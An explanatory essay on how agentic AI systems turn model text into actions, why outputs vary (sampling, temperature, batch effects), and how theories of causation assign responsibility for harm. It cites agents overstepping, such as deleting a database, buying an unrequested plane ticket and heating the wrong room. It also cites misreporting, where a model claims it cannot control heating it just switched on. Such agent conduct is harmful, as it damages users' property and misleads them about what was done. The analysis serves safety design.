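# Unpredictable language model output as a cause of harm done by ordinary software, and who is responsible

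## How a model's text becomes an action by ordinary software

An agentic system is a language model joined to ordinary software that reads the model's text and carries out the operations it specifies. NIST, the US standards agency, gives nearly the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Such systems now write and run code, manage files, book travel and send email. Some have done damage, and the usual example is a coding agent that deletes a company's database.

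People then tend to blame either the model, as the random and uncontrolled part of an otherwise predictable machine, or whoever connected a text generator to something that could break. Testing either position requires knowing exactly where the text stops and the action starts.

### The loop

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the incoming text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. It runs the model on those numbers, draws new tokens according to the probabilities (sampling), and translates the result back into text. That text is the entire output, so even an instruction to wipe a disk has no effect on the disk unless another program reads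 the text and acts on it.

The model also keeps nothing from one request to the next. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a post on the engineer Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, demonstrates this with a toy chatbot. Rescorla typed "My shirt is blue", then asked what colour the shirt was, and the chatbot replied that it had no way of seeing it. Rescorla fixed this by having the software resend the whole conversation with every new message. So apart from its training, a model has only the text that a program sends it.

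That program is the wrapper: the ordinary software around a model that sends it text, reads its replies and runs the actions they ask for. Engineers also call it a harness or a scaffold. Once the wrapper has tools to offer, the exchange takes four steps:

1. The wrapper adds a description of each tool to the text it sends. A tool is a function in ordinary code, and the description gives its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. Rescorla's first tool has the name "read_temperature" and requires one input, the name of a room.
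2. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a piece of output in a fixed format that names a function and supplies the inputs.
3. The wrapper recognises the format and runs the function, where it would otherwise have shown the text to the user.
4. The wrapper appends the function's result to the conversation, as more text, and sends everything back to the model.

The wrapper repeats this until a reply contains no tool call. According to Bolin, a single user request can set off hundreds of calls.

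Rescorla writes that the tool call in step 2 is "just some text the model spits out". The companies that sell the models describe the division of labour in the same way. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* tells the programmer, "you must execute it and return the result". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which Claude without tools can read a receipt but not file it.

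Claude, in turn, never receives the code behind a tool, only its description and the output it returns. Rescorla's "read_temperature" tool has no thermometer and always returns 25, and the model's next reply gives the room temperature as 25°C.

Step 3 usually runs on a computer belonging to the company that built the application. But for web search, fetching web pages and some code execution, Anthropic runs the function on its own servers, and several rounds of the loop may finish before the customer's program receives anything. In those cases the model's text is still separate from the software that acts on it, but Anthropic runs both.

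Wrappers also differ in how much they leave to the model's output. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, contrasts two designs. In the older one, the programmer fixes the sequence of steps and calls the model at set points. In the newer one, the programmer fixes only the conditions under which the model's output may determine the sequence. Liu divides the newer kind of wrapper into eight layers, each with a question that its designer has to settle. The fifth layer's question is under what conditions a proposed action may become an external one. The designer can, for example, set permission rules, require a pause for human approval, or run the action in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. A wrapper can also carry out every proposed action, and a small one can easily end up doing so without anyone having considered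 the question.

### The thermostat

In Rescorla's example, a user asked mistral-small, a model that runs on modest hardware, to use the available tools to find the current temperature. The tool requires a room, but the request did not name one. On some runs the model filled in "living room", the wrapper ran the function, and the user got a temperature. On other runs the model asked which room the user meant, and no function ran. Rescorla does not say how often each happened, but describes the behaviour as nondeterministic and dependent on the model.

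Mistral-small comes with default instructions to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. If these runs used those instructions, they worked only some of the time.

The wrapper was the same on every run. It checks only whether a function with the requested name exists, then runs that function with whatever inputs arrived. Rescorla adds a second tool, "turn_on_heat", whose description also requires a room. Asked to read the living room's temperature and turn on the heat if it was under 40°C, the model produced a correct call for the reading, then a call for the heating that didn't specify a room. The wrapper ran it anyway. This did no harm because the toy function ignores its inputs and returns "The heat is now on". With real radiators, the outcome would have depended on whether the function's author had anticipated a missing room and how they had chosen to handle it.

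Small changes in the surrounding text also changed the model's output. When Rescorla removed the instruction to use the right tool for the heating, the model returned a message that it could not control physical devices, with no heating call. When the heating function returned an empty result instead of a sentence, the model's output triggered the function, but the model then returned a closing message that it had no way to control any heating system, so anyone relying on that message would have believed the heating was off.

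Better models guess missing values less often, but they still do it. Anthropic's current guide, *Tool use with Claude*, describes almost the same case, in which a weather tool requires a place and the user doesn't name one. Claude Opus, the more capable model, is "much more likely" to ask for the place. Claude Sonnet may ask, especially if instructed to think first, or it may fill in "New York, NY". Anthropic adds that none of this is guaranteed.

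### Who can change what

Several people could have kept the thermostat from heating the wrong room, at different points. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI. A user outside Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. Whoever built the assistant could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have chosen not to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues observe that each can arguably blame the others, since any of them could have prevented the mistake.

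They group building and running a system under one role, the "system deployer". Splitting that role in two, for five parties in total, is useful because the person who writes a wrapper and the person who gives it access to a database are often strangers.

The developer trains the model and can change which outputs are likely. Anthropic, for example, constructs ambiguous situations in training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. It reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. The developer also trains the model to produce tool calls. For a handful of common tools, such as those for running commands and editing files, Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the tools' exact formats. The developer usually can't see what software a particular customer has connected to the model.

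The integrator wrote the wrapper, chose its tools and checks, and probably has the most options of anyone. OpenAI advises integrators to switch on a strict mode that makes each call fit the tool's description, to restrict which tools are available at a given moment, and to have code supply any input the application already has. Strict mode would have blocked the heating call with no room, but not the one with "living room", which is a well-formed room name. To catch that one, the integrator would need a different check, such as asking the user to confirm any room they hadn't named. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, recommends deterministic limits wherever possible, such as access controls that make a tool impossible to call, instead of written instructions not to call it.

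The tool provider wrote the function or runs the service behind it, and is often an outside company. The airline in the cheesecake story is a tool provider, as is anyone who publishes a tool for other people's agents. Their precautions can matter a lot because the wrapper may not supply any. Bolin explains that Codex isolates commands run through its built-in tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own safeguards. In the first version of its framework, IMDA suggested looking for suppliers who offer limited-scope access keys and logs of every tool call.

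The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and grants it access. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles password resets without an engineer. When a connection between systems fails, the agent may diagnose the fault, but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not handle security changes. Dayos built the agent itself, so it was the integrator as well as the operator.

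The remaining party is the user, who gives the system its task and could have named the room. In some products the user can also control which actions run. Anthropic lets people set each of Claude's actions to run freely, wait for approval, or not run at all, though it acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval.

One person can hold several of these roles. Rescorla was the integrator, tool provider, operator and user, and the only other party was Mistral, which trained the model.

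### The argument and its rival

Suppose now that the radiators are real. A user tells the system to turn on the heat and names no room, meaning the study. The model fills in "living room", the wrapper heats the living room all weekend, and a cello there dries out and cracks. Had the same request gone in a minute later, the model might have returned a question and the cello would be fine. The case for blaming the model goes like this:

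1. The wrapper is deterministic: given the same input and the same internal state, it does the same thing.
2. The model's output is random.
3. So differences in behaviour between runs come from the model.
4. So the model is the uncontrolled part of the system.
5. So the model is the cause of the harm.
6. So responsibility lies with the model, or with nobody.

The first two premises are close to how engineers usually talk. Educated Guesswork includes both, referring to "deterministic agent wrapper code" and saying that language models "usually do not have deterministic behavior". Aalto University's course material *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* similarly describes the application executing a "deterministic function" after the model has selected it. Neither source draws the conclusions.

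Step 3 works by elimination, holding everything else constant. Step 4 goes from variation to a lack of control, step 5 from a lack of control to causation, and step 6 from causation to responsibility. The argument includes the words "or with nobody" because many people doubt that a model can be responsible for anything. If the model was the cause but can't be responsible, it is hard to see who else would be responsible for the cello.

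The rival argument starts from the loop itself:

- (A) A model's output is text, and text changes nothing by itself.
- (B) It has an effect only when software runs a function because of it.
- (C) Somebody wrote that software, and somebody gave it access to the thing it damaged.
- (D) So the cause of the harm is whoever let software act on the text, and the responsibility is theirs.

This side can also quote Rescorla's post, which says that "all the tool action happens in the wrapper code". On this view, the interesting fact about the thermostat is that the wrapper would have heated, without checking, any room the model named on any run.

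People who blame the model and people who blame the connection can both accept the account of the loop above, but they make different comparisons. Those who blame the model compare a run in which it guessed with a run in which it asked a question. The wrapper is the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference between them. Those who blame the connection compare the system as built with the same model attached to nothing. In that case, the words "living room" would have appeared on a screen and the radiator would have stayed cold.

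## Random, unpredictable and uncontrolled are three different things

The case for blaming the model moves from "random" to "uncontrolled" with little argument. A component is random if chance affects what it does. It is unpredictable to a given person if they can't, with the means they have, know in advance what it will do. It is uncontrolled if nobody can shape what it is likely to do or stop its output from taking effect. A component often has one of these properties without the others, and in those cases premises 1 to 4 are doubtful.

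### Where the chance comes in

For any piece of text, a model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set.

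An agent might have three possible next actions, each treated here as a single token. "Ask" (put a question to the user) has a score of 5, "read a file" has 3, and "delete" has 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5. The chance of "delete" is 1 in 169.5, or about 0.6%.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 98.2% | 87.6% | 69.0% |
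| read a file | 1.8% | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| delete | 0.004% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, explains that a higher temperature flattens the distribution, which makes unlikely outputs more likely. A lower temperature makes them less likely, but no positive temperature reduces the probability of "delete" to exactly zero. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so engineers use "temperature 0" to mean always choosing the highest-scoring option.

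Up to this point, chance plays no part, because the scores come from a long series of multiplications and additions. Chance enters only when a few lines of ordinary code use a random number generator to draw one option, and even then the draw is random only to someone who doesn't know the generator's state. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a server they built to run models reproducibly. They treat sampling as "a deterministic function of logits and explicit per-request sampler state", where the logits are the scores.

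This makes the first two premises harder to defend. A model given the same text and generator state can meet the standard of determinism that premise 1 applies to the wrapper. Its output looks random to users because they can't see the generator, but if hidden state made output random, plenty of ordinary software would be random too.

### Ordinary software varies too

A program sends a payment, waits five seconds for confirmation, and tries again if none arrives. The customer pays once on a fast connection, but on a slow one the first payment may go through while its confirmation is delayed, so the customer pays twice. The program contains no random number generator. The number of payments depends on the state of the network, which neither the programmer nor the customer can know in advance.

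People who test agents have to deal with several sources of randomness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sampling and the behaviour of outside services, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) adds tool execution and timing.

Step 3 attributes the differences between runs to the model, so it needs evidence that everything else stayed constant. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models from 2024 and 2025 ran each of 19 tasks ten times. Since the tools could not vary, the differences had to come from the models' output. The runs mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs to those tools were less similar, at 0.69, though much of the difference was harmless, such as a differently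 worded search.

Variation between runs can be harmful. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replayed 50 medical record-keeping tasks five times each with every input fixed. It used two small open models, so its rates probably don't apply to the best current ones. With the larger model at a temperature of 0.7, at least one run placed an order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, some runs placed an order and others placed none. In 28, the runs that did place orders recorded different codes, values or doses.

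Step 3 is true under these conditions. In a live system, with a real network and files that other programs also change, someone would have to check the logs before concluding that step 3 is true.

### One run and five hundred

Anyone watching the three-action agent at T = 1 can be fairly confident that the next run won't delete anything, but can't be sure. Over 500 independent runs they can be confident of the opposite. The chance of at least one deletion is

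1 − (1 − 0.0059)^500 ≈ 95%

and the expected number is about three. An integrator who tries the agent ten times before release, meanwhile, has a 94% chance of seeing no deletion at all. Halving the temperature cuts the risk over 500 runs to about 2%, but a service that gets through 67,000 runs is back at 95%.

In practice the probability differs from one request to the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the general formula for the chance that at least one request produces the behaviour, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that request i does. They found that much of the risk often sits in the few requests with the highest probabilities, so an average of 0.6% could mean that most requests are nearly safe and a handful are not. They also found that a developer can estimate the risk in advance, though only roughly. When they used 900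 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output on each. It would produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any particular day is 63%, so some days would have none and others two or three.

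Agents also have steady overall success rates but inconsistent results on individual tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, reports a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points in GPT-5.4's success rate across three runs of the whole test. Bjarnason and colleagues found inconsistency on individual tasks in 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software faults. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, fixed about 34% of the faults on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it fixed 53% at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

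This is partly because an agent's run contains many draws. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, notes that two runs match only if every draw comes out the same, so the chance of a match shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. With the scores above and T = 1, two runs agree on one action 78% of the time but on ten in a row only 8% of the time. *Agentic Security* recommends taking decisions away from the sampler and treats a lower temperature as a secondary measure. Which helps more depends on the scores, though. In this example, cutting the ten draws to five raises the chance of a match to 29%, while halving the temperature raises it to 70%.

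Whether an output is unpredictable therefore depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. Neither a user making one request nor a company with logs of a million can tell whether a particular request will go wrong, but the company can know roughly how many will, which bears on what it can be blamed for.

### Temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from sampling, but the same request can still produce different outputs. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

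All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. They differed at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that output doesn't vary mainly because a chip runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, which had been a common explanation.

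A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores on a busy server and on a quiet one. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

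On a commercial service, other people's requests can therefore change the answer a user gets. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but no user can see the whole set. The trained network's numbers stay the same throughout, and the variation comes from the software that runs it.

The lab then replaced the routines responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. The new routines made the server slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the new routines, or 42 after some improvement.

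Deterministic output has since become faster. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for it could cut a server's throughput by 56%, and suggested this was why people mostly used the feature for debugging and verification. By November, Xin, Feng and colleagues had a version, described in *Detent* (2026), that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

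Besides batch size, output can vary with how servers split long requests into pieces and reuse earlier calculations. When Qin and colleagues varied all three, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, passed most of the tests with one small model and failed some tests of every kind with another. Qin and colleagues' own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons. Engineers seem to have largely solved the problem of removing the randomness, at least for the models tested so far.

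### Repeatable and still surprising

Suppose an integrator accepts that tradeoff and gets a fully deterministic model. The model is guaranteed to give the same output when it receives the same text with the same generator state. Qin and colleagues note that their definition doesn't require the output to be right, so a server that computed the same wrong scores every time would satisfy it.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make the output safe either. In the worked example it eliminates "delete", but only because "delete" has the lowest score. If another request gave "delete" the highest score, the model would delete on every run at temperature 0, whereas at temperature 1 it would sometimes ask. A lower temperature can also make an agent worse at its job. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the faults at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature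 0, where its results still varied from run to run.

Determinism also doesn't let anyone foresee what the model will do with a request that nobody has tried. Real requests rarely repeat exactly, because the name, the date or the contents of a file will differ. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An integrator who runs a single test at temperature 0 therefore learns only how the model responds to that wording.

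If the model is deterministic, the integrator can run the exact request on an isolated copy of the system, look at the result, and then run it for real. This is useful only if the files and outside services also behave the same way the second time.

Output can also surprise a user without any randomness, because an instruction can have several valid readings. *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions*, a note on how to design such systems, distinguishes this from variation between runs. Its example is a request to make a piece of code more readable, which could mean renaming the variables, splitting up a long function or adding comments. A deterministic model would make the same kind of change every time, but the user still couldn't have predicted from the request which kind it would be.

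The cello's owner is in that position. If the model had filled in "living room" on every run, the cello would still have cracked and the user would have been just as surprised. It would have helped to name the room in the request, but not to run the request again.

The two problems do tend to occur together. In Yagubyan's experiment, the inputs to the tools agreed less on ambiguous tasks (0.52) than on clear ones (0.72), though only four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous. This is probably because the model gives several readings of an ambiguous task a substantial probability, and random sampling then determines which one the user gets. According to the design note, this variation misleads people into blaming noise and adjusting the temperature when the fault is in the instruction.

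### Two powers of control

If the three-action agent's wrapper permits only "ask" and "read a file", the model still has a 0.6% chance of outputting "delete", and after 500 runs the logs will almost certainly contain an attempt. But no file will have been deleted, because the wrapper never runs the delete function. The wrapper controls deletions without making the output any less random. If a model is instead set to temperature 0 and its wrapper runs everything it receives, the output is not random but deletions are uncontrolled.

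Control here means the power to influence which outputs are likely and the power to block an output from taking effect. Each party has some of both.

| | Shaping | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | training; sometimes the temperature | filters that decline requests |
| Integrator | instructions, tool descriptions, choice of model | permitted actions, checks, approval steps |
| Tool provider | the text that a function returns | refusing invalid requests |
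| Operator | which tasks the system gets | which accounts and data it can reach |
| User | the wording of the request | refusing approval, where the product asks for it |

The developer can shape the output most deeply, because training changes the scores themselves. Lowering the score of "delete" from 0 to −5 would cut its chance at T = 1 to 0.004%, about as low as halving the temperature would, but it would leave the balance between the other two actions almost unchanged.

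Who controls the temperature depends on the product. People who run an open model on their own machine can set it freely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells integrators to leave temperature out of their requests, so for those models the setting stays with the developer. Integrators can still choose an effort level, which affects how much the model reasons before it answers. If they blame sampling for an accident with one of these models, they are blaming a setting they could not control.

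People closer to the action have most of the power to block it, although the developer has some too. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model comes with safety classifiers that can decline requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Later in the process, the tool provider can also refuse. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, some runs sent an order to the wrong address on the medical record server. The real server would have rejected the order, but the test environment reported success without ever passing it on.

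Step 4 wrongly infers that the model is the uncontrolled part because it is the part that varies. In the cello case, Mistral could have made the guess less likely, and the integrator could have blocked it. If the guess went unchecked, that was because of how they had set things up, and a model that gave the same answer every time would have been no better controlled.

The worry behind step 4 still has some merit, because neither power is complete. Training can make an output very rare, but at any positive temperature the formula gives it some probability, so it will appear in enough runs. A list of permitted actions works well when harmful actions look different from useful ones, but a coding agent that has to delete temporary files needs "delete" on its list. The integrator then has to limit which files the agent can reach, or write a check that tells a temporary file from the customer database.

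## Whether a chance output can be the cause of a harm

Step 5 of the case for blaming the model goes from "the model is the uncontrolled part" to "the model is the cause of the harm". Even if the earlier steps were sound, step 5 would require that a chance event can cause something, and that this one is *the* cause, ahead of everything else the harm depended on. Most philosophers who work on causation now accept that chance events can have causes and can be causes, but their reasons for accepting this also cast doubt on calling the chance event *the* cause.

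### The revolver and the cat

In 1972 the philosophers Fred Dretske and Aaron Snyder published a thought experiment, which Lauwers (1978) quotes at length in *A Reexamination of Causal Irregularity*. A box contains a random device. When someone switches it on, it ends in one of 100 equally likely states through a quantum process, such as an electron hitting one of 100 marked areas on a screen. A loaded revolver attached to the box fires if and only if the device ends in state 17. Some people put the box next to a cat, point the revolver at it and switch on the device. The device ends in state 17, and the revolver fires and kills the cat.

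Dretske and Snyder expect the cat's owner to insist that these people killed it, and they agree with the owner. The people's actions caused the death, even though the same actions in identical circumstances would usually leave the cat alive. Dretske and Snyder conclude that one event can cause another even if similar events usually don't have that result.

The set-up resembles the three-action agent. The agent has a 0.6% chance of "delete" per run at T = 1, and the cat has a 1% chance of being shot. Like the wrapper, the revolver turns one particular result into damage. The owner blames the people who pointed a gun at his cat and left it to chance whether the gun fired, rather than state 17 or the device.

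The example threatens a view that goes back to David Hume, that a cause is an event of a kind that is always followed by a certain kind of effect. Beauchamp (1973) replied to the example in *On Causal Irregularity*, and Dretske and Snyder (1973) answered in *Causality and Sufficiency*. Lauwers returned to the case five years later. Beauchamp and Rosenberg (1981) later defended Hume's views against modern criticism in general in *Hume and the problem of causation*.

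A defender of Hume could argue that the cause is a later event, state 17, because whenever the device reaches that state with a working revolver attached and a cat in the line of fire, the cat dies. People who blame the model argue the same way about the output "delete". The regularity is real, but it holds only if it includes the revolver and the cat. When the same device is alone on a bench, it reaches state 17 in about one run out of 100, and nothing happens. Treating state 17 as the cause therefore doesn't remove the role of the people, who are the reason the revolver was pointing at the cat.

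Another possible reply is that "you killed my cat" expresses blame and makes no claim about causes. This doesn't fit the other 99 outcomes. If the device had stopped at state 18, the people would have behaved just as badly and the owner could reasonably be furious, but nobody would say they had killed the cat. The word "killed" must report something besides bad behaviour. (How much people deserve blame for setting up a risk is a separate problem.)

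For software, at least, the best reply is that the circumstances weren't identical. Dretske and Snyder rule this out for the cat by making the device quantum-mechanical, but they couldn't rule it out for an ordinary sampler, which is deterministic. So a follower of Hume can find a regularity behind a deletion by an agent that the cat's case lacks. But that regularity has to cover the text, the scores, the generator state, the wrapper and the wrapper's permissions, and it is no reason to pick out the model from that list.

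### Causes that don't guarantee their effects

In 1965, John Mackie proposed a version of the regularity view that allows for long lists of conditions. His essay, reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's *Causation* (1993), begins with a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't enough to start the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. It wasn't necessary either, since a knocked-over oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire.

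A deletion fits this pattern well. The output "delete", a credential that allows deletion and the lack of any confirmation step are together enough to destroy a database, but no two of them are enough without the third. The set is not necessary, because a failed disk could also have destroyed the database. The missing confirmation step corresponds to Mackie's missing sprinkler. On this account the model's output and the credential have the same standing as causes.

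Mackie's account does less well with the cat. State 17, the loaded revolver and its aim are together sufficient for the death, so aiming the revolver was a cause. But switching on the device isn't part of any set sufficient for state 17, because nothing determined that state 17 would occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains that an event that nothing determines has no sufficient condition. The account therefore implies that the people killed the cat by aiming the revolver and that switching on the device contributed nothing, which is hard to believe.

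In her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination*, also in Sosa and Tooley's collection, Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the assumption that a cause must make its effect inevitable. She argued that an effect comes from its cause, whether or not it had to. Someone who catches a contagious disease after being near exactly one person who has it knows where they caught it, even though no doctor could have told them beforehand that they would. In another example, which Anscombe took from Richard Feynman, a Geiger counter near radioactive material sets off a bomb if it reaches a certain reading. Nothing determines in advance whether it will, but if the bomb goes off, there is no doubt about the cause.

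*What does Causality have to do with Necessity?*, a paper on the lecture, discusses objections to these arguments. One is that the contact was only part of the cause of the illness, and may have guaranteed it when combined with the patient's age, the lack of a vaccination and the stuffy room. Another is that "comes from" is so close in meaning to "is an effect of" that it explains very little. Both objections seem fair, but neither supports step 5. If a complete set of conditions guaranteed the deletion, the credential was one of them. If nothing guaranteed it, the deletion still came from a system to which somebody had given the credential.

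### Three conditions for one deletion

Structural models make these comparisons exact. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the method. A structural model represents a situation as variables, with equations that fix their values. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one sets it to the different value, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates.

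Four variables are enough for an accident with the three-action agent:

- O is the model's output: "ask", "read a file" or "delete".
- C is 1 if the agent's credential allows deletion, and 0 if it doesn't.
- K is 1 if the wrapper has a confirmation step, and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is 1 if the agent destroys the database, and 0 if it doesn't.

The equation for the harm is

H = 1 if O = "delete", C = 1 and K = 0; otherwise H = 0.

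This assumes that anyone who saw the confirmation request would refuse it. The first row below describes the accident, and each other row changes one detail.

| | O | C | K | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | delete | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| different output | ask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| read-only credential | delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| confirmation step | delete | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the factor was present, the harm occurred, and the harm would not have occurred if that factor had been different in some way. The output, the credential and the missing confirmation step are all but-for causes. Halpern proves that every but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition he developed with Judea Pearl, so all three factors are causes whichever version is used.

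The table counts equally against the rival argument, which concludes that the cause of the harm is whoever let software act on the text, because changing the output alone would also have saved the database. Each side identifies a real but-for cause but wrongly treats it as the only one.

With more variables, the user's decision to start the task and the developer's decision to release the model would also pass the test, so the list would grow beyond three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of causation normally try to explain what makes something *a* cause. Which one people call "the cause" may depend on their interests and expectations, so step 5 also needs an argument about those.

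### When something else would have destroyed it anyway

The but-for test is known to miss a cause when something else would have produced the same result. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

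The same thing can easily happen with software. Suppose an agent deletes a database at 2:00 a.m., and a forgotten clean-up script would have deleted it at 2:05. The database would have been lost even without the agent, so the model's output fails the but-for test, and so do the agent's credential and the missing confirmation step.

Halpern's modified definition deals with this by letting one hold other facts fixed. In a given model, X = x is a cause of a harm if three conditions hold:

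1. X really had the value x, and the harm really happened.
2. There is some other value x′, and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the harm doesn't happen when X is x′ and everything in W keeps the value it actually had.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. In the story, the script never deleted the database, because there was nothing left to delete at 2:05. If we hold that fact fixed and change the model's output to "ask", the database survives, so the output was a cause. The credential and the missing confirmation step were causes for the same reason. The script was not a cause, because the agent would have deleted the database at 2:00 without it, whichever other facts we hold at their actual values.

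The modified definition also helps when two people are each inclined to blame the other. Suppose two administrators have separately given the agent a credential that allows deletion. Each can truthfully say that the accident would have happened without their credential. Under the modified definition, the two credentials together are a cause, and each is part of it. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, each is a cause by itself, because that definition also lets us suppose the other credential was never given. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition.

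If the logs show that the wrapper used the first administrator's credential, the answer changes. A more detailed model would have a variable for which credential was used, and the unused one would then be in the same position as the script. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that two closely related models of the same event can lead to different conclusions. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful. Anyone who applies it to an accident therefore has to defend the choice of variables too, and will need logs detailed enough to do so.

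### Raising the chance

Every equation so far has given a single result. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that the vast majority of work on the causes of particular events makes the same assumption. We can keep this assumption for an ordinary sampler by including the state of its random number generator among the background conditions. For cases where the state is unknown or the chance is real, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) allows an equation to have several possible results.

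In the case of the cracked cello, if the integrator had told the model to ask about missing rooms, it might have asked, or it might still have guessed. The missing instruction therefore fails a strict test, which requires that the cello would definitely have survived, but passes Beckers's version of dependence, which requires only that it *might* have. If the wrapper had instead asked the user to confirm any room they hadn't named, the cello would definitely have survived, assuming the user noticed the mistake. That change doesn't alter the model's input, so Beckers holds the output fixed, and the wrapper stops it from being carried out.

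Asking only whether the output might have been different is a weak test, however. Any change to the request leads to a fresh draw, which might come out differently even if the change made a bad guess more likely. By that standard, almost every word of the request contributed to the cracked cello. To find out which words mattered, one needs to know how they changed the probability of a bad guess.

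*A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn, 2011) describes David Lewis's account of chancy causation, which requires that the effect would have been less likely, by a large factor, without the cause. If the people had left the device switched off, the cat's chance of dying from a shot at that moment would have been roughly zero. Switching it on raised that chance to 1%, which is a small increase in absolute terms but an enormous one as a factor, so on Lewis's account it caused the death. Mackie's account couldn't deliver that result. Giving an agent a credential that allows deletion likewise raises its chance of deleting something from zero to 0.6% per run.

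A simpler probabilistic test says that C causes E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

In words, E is more likely when C happens than when it doesn't. That isn't enough to make C a cause of E. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both. The standard repair is to compare cases with the same background conditions. At a given air pressure, the barometer reading doesn't change the chance of a storm.

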